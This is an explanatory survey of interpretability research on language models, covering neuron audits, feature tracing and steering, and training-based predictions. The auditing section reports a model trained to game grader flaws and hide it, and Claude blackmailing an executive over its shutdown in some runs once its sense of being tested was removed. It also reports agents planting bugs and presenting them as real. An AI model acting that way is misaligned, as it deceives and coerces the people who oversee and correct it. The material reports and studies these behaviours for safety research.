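The first factor acts as a gate. If g is −4, the factor is only −0.07, so the activation stays close to zero whatever u is. If g is 4, the factor is 3.93, and the activation is about 7.9 when u is 2 and −7.9 when u is −2. A neuron can thus have one function when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. Such a neuron would count as two successes in an audit that scores each pole separately, but might count as a failure in one that scores whole neurons.

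The two GPT-2 XL figures avoid that problem, and with a sample of 500, the sampling error on the 70% is only about four points either way. But the two figures measure different things. Qwen3-32B, for example, has a neuron that responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Someone could fairly say that it mainly responds to the *Titanic*. But a person who knew only that description would predict no response to a passage about steam engines, and would score lower on a test like OpenAI's. Part of the rise from 1.7% may come from better tools, but part comes from using a less demanding test.

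Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also objects that there was no like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%. Mowshowitz still considers the essay an important update about how these models form, and blames some of its admirers for the hype. Cammarata also warns against relying on a single score, because the result depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as "one thing".

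Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and studied the network that adds, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes Nanda as saying that the work is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". It also reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, replied with a parable and did not accept the essay's conclusions.

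### Testing the descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gave a stricter answer to the charge of looseness, using the technical results promised in the essay. The study used a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, the MLP neurons are divided into groups called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them.

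When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and sorted these connections into "modes", or distinct uses. Most neurons had a single mode or one clearly dominant mode. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

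AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested these in several ways. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions pass this version of the prediction test, but it is fairly easy. If a neuron fires for Colorado but not Utah, the description "American states" would still separate passages about Colorado from random text, although it would be wrong about Utah. High accuracy can also mislead when firing is rare. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the predictions are wrong for 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the model would correctly predict firing 95 times and wrongly predict it 4,995 times.

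In the second, more demanding test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put in activations simulated from the description. When the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. By the standard of the replacement test, the descriptions are therefore partly adequate, at least for one neuron at a time. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions give some control over the neurons.

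inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that the evidence for sparse activity came from a single model and left out an expert that is always on. With that expert included, the share of active neurons kept under the same rule rises from about 8% to 18%. The post also asked how many neurons each of 23 models must keep if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Larger models may have neater neurons and still leave far more for a reader to put together.

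### What a neuron adds

A good description of what makes a neuron fire may miss what the neuron does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that raises the probability of the word "John" in two prompts that have almost nothing else in common. In one, the model has to name the author of the fourth Gospel, and in the other it has to name John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John, although "adds John" explains both cases.

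Neurons look less mixed when judged by their output. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, because the concept a neuron adds could serve different purposes on different occasions. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent related concepts, so a reader can follow how the model recalls the fact, but no single dictionary entry contains it.

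*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* uses single neurons, chosen for their meaning, to detect harmful text and to change a model's behaviour. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to change behaviour worked about as well as steering methods that need training. This is evidence under the control test, and it doesn't depend on whether 90% of neurons are readable, because the experimenter needs only a few good ones.

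### What a complete dictionary would leave out

Even if researchers had an accurate description of what makes every neuron fire and what it adds, Nanda's main worry would remain, that a neuron's role can depend on what else is active. In Nanda's deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with something that represents socks.

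Simple addition can produce such an effect. Suppose a model chooses the reply with the highest score, and a harmless reply scores 1 while a harmful one scores 0. Two neurons each add 0.6 to the harmful reply's score. Either one alone leaves the harmless reply ahead, but together they raise the harmful reply's score to 1.2, so the model chooses it. Both dictionary entries could be correct without any neuron representing the plan. A reader would have to consider the two neurons together, and GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons.

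The dictionary would also omit the attention layers, which control what information reaches each neuron from earlier in the text. In the small network that adds, two of the attention heads did some of the multiplication, so a list of what its 512 units respond to would leave out a step of the algorithm.

The 2.9% rise in loss is an average over ordinary text, so it could also miss large effects on rare behaviour. Suppose the average loss is 2, and removing weak activations adds 10 to the loss on one token in 10,000. The average rises by 0.001, or 0.05%, which nobody would notice, even if that token determined whether the model deceived someone. Similarly, if a model has a million neurons and readers understand 97% of its two million poles, there are 60,000 poles they don't understand, and those could be important.

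Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). This could be true even if most neurons have a main job, because the percentage of parts researchers have labelled doesn't measure how much of the computation they can explain. Someone could label every transistor in the game console's chip by what makes it switch on and still not find the adder. Olah had raised the same problem in a note published by Anthropic, where he asked how researchers could get from many understandable pieces to an understanding of the whole model.

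Cammarata expects a complete map to help with this, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword. Some evidence already supports working with neurons in groups. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as small and as faithful to the model as circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders. So although a large model needs hundreds of thousands of neurons for a token, a reader who wants to explain one choice, such as "are" instead of "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", needs only the entries for the neurons in that circuit and an account of how they affect one another.

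## Tracing and steering computation in language models

Explaining how a language model produces one answer requires connecting many of its parts, which a dictionary of neurons only lists. Researchers have tried to trace these connections between features, which are directions or patterns in the model's activations that each represent one concept. They test an explanation by changing a feature and checking whether the model's output changes as expected.

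### Rewriting activations as a few features

Much of this work started before the neuron audits of 2026, when most researchers thought superposition made single neurons unreadable. Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a feature's direction, and each f says how active that feature is. Most of the f's are zero on any given token. A common training method minimises

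(error in rebuilding x) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where λ sets the penalty for using features.

The three concepts stored in two neurons show why the penalty matters. Their directions were A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). If the neurons' activations are (−1, 1.74), the autoencoder can rebuild them exactly as either 2B or A + 3B + C, because A, B and C add up to zero. The activities sum to 2 in the first version and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours the simpler interpretation, that only B is present.

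Bricken and colleagues used an autoencoder to break down the activity of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A person who rated features and neurons without knowing which were which found the features much easier to interpret.

### From features to a graph

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, introduced attribution graphs to fill this gap. The method has four steps:

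1. Train a simplified copy of the model, in which features replace the neurons of the MLP layers. The part that supplies these features is called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict what the MLP layers add instead of rebuilding its own input.
2. Run the model on one prompt. Give the copy the original's attention patterns, and add "error nodes" to make up any remaining difference between the two.
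3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.
4. Discard the small contributions and group related features by hand.

With the attention patterns fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions. If a feature has an activation of 2 and its link to a later feature has a strength of 0.4, it contributes 0.8 to the later feature's input.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released the year before, using a copy of the model with 30 million features.

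### How Claude adds 36 and 59

One of their graphs traces how the model gets 95 from 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. The first path estimates the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The second finds the last digit exactly. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a "lookup" feature for that pair, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

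The exact path performs a kind of modular addition, since it uses only the last digit of each number. It seems to rely on a memorised table, whereas the small network that adds modulo 113 uses circles.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before, including an estimate of the sum where the school method would carry the 1. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do them by a separate process. Nothing in training required the two to agree. The model's explanation gives the right answer and a valid method, but apparently not the method it used.

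### Testing the account

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that hardly look like arithmetic. One is a table of astronomical measurements in which each period lasts 38 or 39 minutes. When a period starts at minute 6, the model predicts that it will end at minute 45. Another is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Its first volume came out in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and the model has to add 36 and 59 to complete the date as 1995.

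In an intervention on this reference, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The account predicts this change because 9 + 9 ends in 8. The result is good evidence under the control test, since only the last digit changed.

Similar swaps worked for other kinds of reasoning. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph contains an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer became "Sacramento". The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to reason in two steps and use a shortcut at the same time.

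In another case, the model wrote a rhyming couplet, and features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were active before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for a different final word as the model wrote the second line, and across 25 poems, 70% of the new lines ended with that word. The model often changed the whole line so that it led naturally to the new word.

### What the copy leaves out

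These results are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in their best cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They found planned rhymes in only about half the poems they examined.

Some of the gaps are visible in the graphs. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, which stand for whatever the copy got wrong. The copy also takes the attention patterns as given, so a graph can show what information an attention head moved but not why it attended to that position. For example, when the model gives the opposite of "small", the feature for opposites seems to work largely by changing where heads attend, and the graph can't show that step.

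Other errors are harder to see. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that the copy can replace a chain of steps with direct links. If the model computes B from A and then C from B, the copy may learn to compute both B and C directly from A. Its outputs on ordinary text would match the model's, but it would wrongly predict that C survives removing B. The study demonstrated this in a small artificial model whose workings were known, and found that the usual penalties on active features can encourage it. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary.

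Interventions on the original model can expose such mistakes, but some confirmed predictions are weaker evidence than others. When Lindsey and colleagues alter a feature, they hold the activations in the layers up to a chosen point at fixed values, so some of the effects the graph predicts in those layers are bound to appear. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

According to Neuronpedia, researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the method. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied it to a mechanism that was already known, as Jonas and Kording applied neuroscience methods to the microprocessor.

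### Steering and the Golden Gate Bridge

The simplest way to use a feature for control is to add its direction to the activations while the model runs:

new h = h + αd

Here h is the list of activations at some layer, d is the feature's direction, and α is the strength of the push. Pushing h along d is called steering. If α is too small, the push has no noticeable effect, and if α is too large, the text becomes incoherent.

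The best-known demonstration, which Willison (2025) called "delightful", was Golden Gate Claude. In 2024 Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It fixed the feature's activation far above its normal range and briefly let the public talk to the altered model. The model brought the bridge into answers on unrelated subjects, and when asked about its physical form, it described itself as the bridge. This showed that the feature affects what the model writes about. It was only half successful as a case of control, because the control test also rules out unwanted effects, such as mentioning the bridge to someone who asks for a recipe.

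### Comparison with simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured both halves. It used two open models from Google, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and hundreds of concepts. In the steering task, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in a given concept. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

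score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a fluent answer about the bridge scores 0 if it ignores the question.

Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 on average, the best fine-tuning method about 0.7, and sparse autoencoders less than 0.2. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at detecting concepts in text, scoring about 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A much simpler method scored about 0.94. It subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the difference as the concept's direction.

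The comparison somewhat favoured the simpler method, which used labelled examples of each concept, while the autoencoders learned their features without labels. But someone who already knows which concept they want can usually write a prompt or collect examples.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025. It tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations, including kinds of request absent from the training data. A linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples, did almost perfectly. Probes that could use only a few autoencoder features did clearly worse on the new kinds of request. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

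In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) questioned how researchers had judged the features. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies of the same models with random weights, then tested automatic descriptions of the features, much as others have done for neurons. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones.

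A random network has learned nothing, yet its features can also score highly, so a high score can't show that a feature belongs to a learned computation. One likely explanation is that text consists of many rare items, and a random network preserves much of this structure. A feature that responds to one particular word is easy to describe in either kind of network. Heap and colleagues found that in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while in random models they stayed tied to one word or a few. The scores missed this difference, but they did separate trained from random networks better in the smallest models.

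### Words a model could say

Some of the best results since then come from a method that doesn't use an autoencoder. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activations that put a model in a position to mention a concept, even if it never does. Their Jacobian lens measures how a tiny change at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and later ones, and averages the effect over 1,000 prompts:

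J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

Combining J with the model's output weights gives one direction for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers can then list the tokens whose directions are most active at any point. Averaging identifies which tokens an activation tends to make the model produce across contexts, not just in one sentence.

When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes how Gurnee and colleagues test the word's role by swapping its strength with that of "ant". If "spider" has a strength of 3 and "ant" 0.5, they set "spider" to 0.5 and "ant" to 3, and leave everything else unchanged. The answer then changes from 8 to 6.

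On 50 questions with a hidden step of this kind, a swap produced the matching answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A broader test checked whether the same swap works across different questions, such as changing France to China in questions about capitals, languages and continents. It succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was applied at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

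The lens directions make up only a small part of the activations, but they disproportionately affect what the model reports. In one experiment, the model was asked to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of each item into a part that lens directions could represent, typically 6 to 7% of the variance, and the rest. Replacing the small part with another item's put that item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while replacing the rest did so in 5%.

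Neel Nanda and two scholars in the MATS research programme, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried to replicate the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They confirmed several of the main findings, including those on translation between languages, but could not replicate the poetry and arithmetic results. Nanda thinks this could be due to mistakes in the attempt or to the model being less capable. His review appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

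### Auditing and training

Auditors, who check models for hidden faults, may benefit most from these tools because they often don't know what to look for. Samuel Marks and colleagues built a test case by training a model to exploit flaws in the systems that grade AI answers, and to hide that it did so. For example, it learned that graders score poems higher when they end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for these flaws that were active in almost every conversation. Suppressing them cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. The Jacobian lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" even when someone asked this model to multiply 17 by 23, but never showed them in a comparison model without the hidden goal.

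Nanda was impressed, but warned that training a model to have an artificial goal may make it dwell on that goal more than a real model would. A real audit of Claude Opus 4.5 avoids this problem. The model received fabricated search results and left them out of its answer without comment. The lens showed "fake" and "injection" while the model was reading the results, which suggests that the model had recognised an attempt to manipulate it. Nanda wrote that this explanation would not have come to mind on a first reading.

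Researchers can also use the lens to investigate why a model behaves well. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given information that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The share of runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Recognising the situation as a test may have contributed to the model's good behaviour. Nanda considers the result suggestive but confounded, because removing those directions may only have stopped the model from writing words like "test", and what it writes early on affects what it does later.

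The same research led to a new training method. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say on reflection should change how it acts when nobody asks it to reflect. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that applied ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions on tasks in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one instead. On a scale where 1 means presenting the planted bug as real, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but had no effect on the model without this training. The improvement on this task therefore seems to depend on the concepts that training had added. On a second test of deception, removing such directions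 undid only part of the gain.

### Control without an account, and an account without control

People can control a model without knowing how it works. Writing a good prompt requires no theory of the model's activations, and prompting was the best steering method in *AxBench*. Steering can also work for a different reason than the researcher thinks. Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country where champagne comes from. Replacing "France" with "China" in the model's activations could change the answer to "Beijing" for either of two reasons, and the output alone wouldn't show which. The model might look up the capital of whichever country its activations represent, or the directions for "France" and "Paris" might overlap, so that the swap pushes the model directly towards "Beijing".

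More detailed experiments can tell them apart. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect at an earlier layer than swapping the answer, which is consistent with a real intermediate step. In Nanda's replication on Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, perhaps because the questions were too easy to need an intermediate step. The problem resembles the non-uniqueness found in small networks.

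A correct account can also fail to give control. When Claude read a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" was active in the lens whatever the task. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "French", the model named the language as French and chose Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage with the same swap, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens correctly showed that the model represented the language, but the model evidently used another representation to write in it. Changing the language of the text would have required finding that representation too.

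Descriptions of features, like those of neurons, can fail because what activates a feature may not show how it affects the output. The model may also have backup routes to the same behaviour, like the shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

### Usefulness as the standard

After the disappointing results of 2025, part of the field began to judge methods by what they let people do. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering models. It would instead start from practical safety problems, measure progress on tasks that stand in for them, and try simple methods first. Heap and colleagues' results strongly support this approach because they show that a feature can look meaningful even in a network that has learned nothing. A method is much less likely to outperform a good prompt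 or a linear probe by accident.

By the same standard, a partial tool is better than none. Nanda expects the Jacobian lens to raise many false alarms and to be more useful for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour than for confirming them. It finds the variables a model is using but reveals little about how the model computes them. An auditor who has other ways to check a suspicion can still benefit from it.

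Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that full understanding remains worth pursuing. He compared it to using a proper debugger instead of printing messages from a faulty program. Full understanding matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as they would for an honest model and one that is only pretending to be honest. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier defended a similar standard, arguing that people judge a microscope by the discoveries it makes possible and should judge methods for studying models the same way.

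The two sides partly want different things. A benchmark needs a known goal and a score, so it suits questions such as whether a request is harmful. It undervalues a method that reveals something nobody had thought to look for, as the lens did with the fabricated search results. But such a discovery still needs to be confirmed, and so far the most convincing confirmations have been practical. Lindsey and colleagues' account of addition, for example, is persuasive mainly because it let them identify which feature to replace to turn 1995 into 1998.

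## Explaining language models by how they are trained

Tracing how a language model produces one answer requires access to its activations and a lot of work, but its main training objective, predicting the next token, is easy to state. If Lillicrap and Kording are right to start from a network's training recipe, researchers should be able to predict a good deal about a language model without examining its weights.

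### Predicting errors from the objective

In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) started from three facts about a language model: it learns to predict the next word, it learns from Internet text, and it is a neural network, so its estimates are never exact. They concluded that a model should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter.

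One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13, or rot-13, turns "chanted" into "punagrq" and "changed" into "punatrq". Only one message fits each coded text, so a decoder doesn't need to know which words are common. But a language model in effect looks for the most probable output given the input, and by Bayes' rule

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

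P(input | output) measures how well a message fits the code, and P(output) measures how likely the message is as ordinary text. If the model computed the fit perfectly, every wrong message would score zero. But suppose it decodes "punagrq" a little unreliably and scores "chanted" as only nine times as good a fit as "changed". If "changed" is 20 times as likely in that sentence, the odds are 20 to 9 in favour of "changed", which is wrong. If the model scored "chanted" as 999 times as good a fit, the odds would be about 50 to 1 in favour of "chanted".

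GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, made this mistake. In the message, names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". It decoded 51% of rot-13 messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do worse at rare tasks than at equally simple common ones. Decoding a cipher that shifts each letter by 12 places is no harder than decoding one that shifts it by 13, but the 13-place shift, called rot-13, is over 100 times as common online, partly because forums use it to hide spoilers. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and under 3% on all the others. Some of its wrong answers were famous quotations, such as "To be or not to be" for a sentence about a doctor of humanities. A system that gets almost no information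 from the code and produces likely text instead would make the same kind of mistake.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 letters and 17% of the time when there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often than "29". The pattern appeared in five models and on 11 tasks.

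These results are good evidence under the prediction test, because the predictions came from the training objective and not from earlier errors. A less obvious prediction, that the probability of the input would usually matter less than the probability of the output, held on most tasks. But the predictions only compare one case with another. The objective doesn't imply the 51% figure, or explain why Claude 3, which also learned by predicting text, could decode some rare shifts well. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), the first version of the study, even calls it remarkable that a next-word predictor can decode rot-13 at all.

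### What later models show

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. McCoy and colleagues repeated some of their tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). On many tasks o1 did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), but it used far more tokens to do so, which showed that the rarer second-letter task was still harder for it.

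The Bayesian account can accommodate this improvement. Working step by step should make a model's reading of the code more exact, so its answer should depend less on how likely the text is. Written instructions may help in the same way. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method that produces general instructions for a task. The method improved decoding most at uncommon shifts, possibly because the instructions covered what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. But GPT-4o got worse with the instructions, often because it confused the positions of "s" and "t".

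Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave small open models random strings of letters and asked which shift of the alphabet had produced them. The strings contained no evidence about the shift, so all 26 possible answers were equally plausible. The models still preferred some shifts to others, but each model had its own preferences, so their shared training objective can't be the whole explanation.

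The strongest current models can avoid the problem by writing programs. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* reports that an engineer used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode, in six hours, an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours*, the model found part of the key and worked out the rest with its own solver. The solver used simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes to a candidate solution and keeps them by a gradually stricter standard. The result shows that a weakness correctly derived from the training objective may matter little once a model has tools, as McCoy and colleagues had suggested, though it doesn't show how well the model decodes by predicting text alone.

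### Is the objective the computational level?

Ku and colleagues place the training objective at Marr's computational level for a practical reason. People wrote the objective, so they understand it well and can reason from it to the parts they don't understand. The computational level also provides an ideal to compare a model with, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1. GPT-4's estimates systematically broke rules of this kind, in ways that resembled people's errors, and these errors need an explanation at the algorithmic level.

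In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly (2026) accepts that next-token prediction is the computational level but denies that it describes the system that training produces. Kelly compares describing a model this way to describing a river as "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain the river's course. Training produces particular structures, such as circuits that copy sequences, and knowing the objective isn't enough to predict which ones. Kelly proposes that language models are systems of "representational compression". This phrase labels the missing algorithmic account but doesn't specify the steps a model takes.

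The addition networks support Kelly's main point, because networks with the same objective may have learned either the clock or the pizza algorithm. But Ku and colleagues also think the algorithm has to be discovered separately, and they recommend different methods for discovering it. They and Kelly therefore disagree less about the facts than about how much the objective explains.

A more basic question is whether the training objective belongs at Marr's computational level, which includes why a problem is the right one to solve. GPT-4's answer, "changed", is reasonable if its problem is to produce likely text, but wrong if its problem is to decode a message. McCoy and colleagues need both descriptions because they explain the error by a mismatch between the objective that shaped the model and the task people use it for. They compare the error to back pain, which humans suffer partly because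 their spines evolved in animals that walked on four legs. On this view, the objective is more like a species' evolutionary history than the function of an organ.

Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls Marr's scheme a "leaky abstraction" for language models because researchers have to justify where they draw the lines between levels. A post of the same name leaves open the question of which explanations would be enough to control a system.

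### Predicting the average error

The most precise predictions based on training concern a model's average loss. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula, called a scaling law, to more than 400 language models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the average loss per token, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.
- N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training data.
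- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results.

They estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Doubling N multiplies the middle term by 2^(−0.34), or 0.79, and lowers the loss to about 1.92. The typical probability of the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 14.7%.

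In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed much of the data from a chart in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted it poorly. Their own fit was E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The two versions give similar losses but can give opposite advice:

| Model | Loss, 2022 fit | Loss, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.937 | 1.974 |
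| 140 billion weights, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.919 | 1.956 |
| 35 billion weights, 2.8 trillion tokens | 1.930 | 1.979 |

The first and last models need about the same amount of computation, which is roughly proportional to N × D. An engineer using the 2022 formula would choose the smaller model with more data, while one using the refit would choose the larger model. Both formulas can therefore do fairly well on the prediction test even though at least one fails the control test.

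Like the universal intelligence score, the loss averages over so much that it reveals little about any particular ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 99%. That lowers the average loss by only 0.0005, less than 3% of the improvement from doubling N. The curve could therefore look almost the same whether or not a model learns to add. The law is even less informative about motives. Two models could have the same loss on ordinary text but act differently when they have a chance to deceive someone, especially after further training with other objectives.

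### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, published in April, see scaling laws as part of an emerging science they call learning mechanics. It would describe how training moves a network's weights, much as mechanics in physics describes how forces move objects. They point out that engineers already know the exact rule by which the weights change and can record every weight at every step. The difficulty is that so many weights affect one another. Simon and colleagues give five lines of evidence that a theory is possible:

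1. Mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly.
2. Networks become simpler to describe as their size approaches infinity. In a very wide layer, theorists can follow the whole population of units and ignore each individual. Depending on how engineers scale the output, such a network either keeps its internal features almost fixed or adapts them to the data.
3. Simple laws describe some overall quantities, including the loss.
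4. Theorists can separate the effects of settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, from those of the network's size.
5. Different networks often end up alike. In one experiment, image generators with different architectures produced almost identical pictures from the same random noise.

Another law of the third kind describes how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. In typical networks trained on all their data at every step, the sharpness rises until it reaches about 2 divided by the learning rate, then stays close to that value. We can see why there is a limit by considering one weight w and a loss of ½kw², where k is the sharpness. Each step multiplies w by 1 − (learning rate × k). With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. At k = 19 the multiplier is −0.9 and w shrinks towards zero, but at k = 21 it is −1.1 and w swings further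 from zero with each step. In real networks, these swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down.

### A network simple enough to solve

The classic solvable case is a deep linear network, which has several layers but never applies a rule such as replacing negative values with zero. Saxe and colleagues solved its training in 2014. The smallest version multiplies its input x by two weights, so its output is w₂w₁x. Suppose the right output is σx and the inputs have an average square of 1. The loss is then ½(σ − w₂w₁)², and training with very small steps changes the weights as follows:

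dw₁/dt = w₂(σ − w₂w₁)

dw₂/dt = w₁(σ − w₂w₁)

If the weights start out equal, they stay equal, and their product s obeys

ds/dt = 2s(σ − s)

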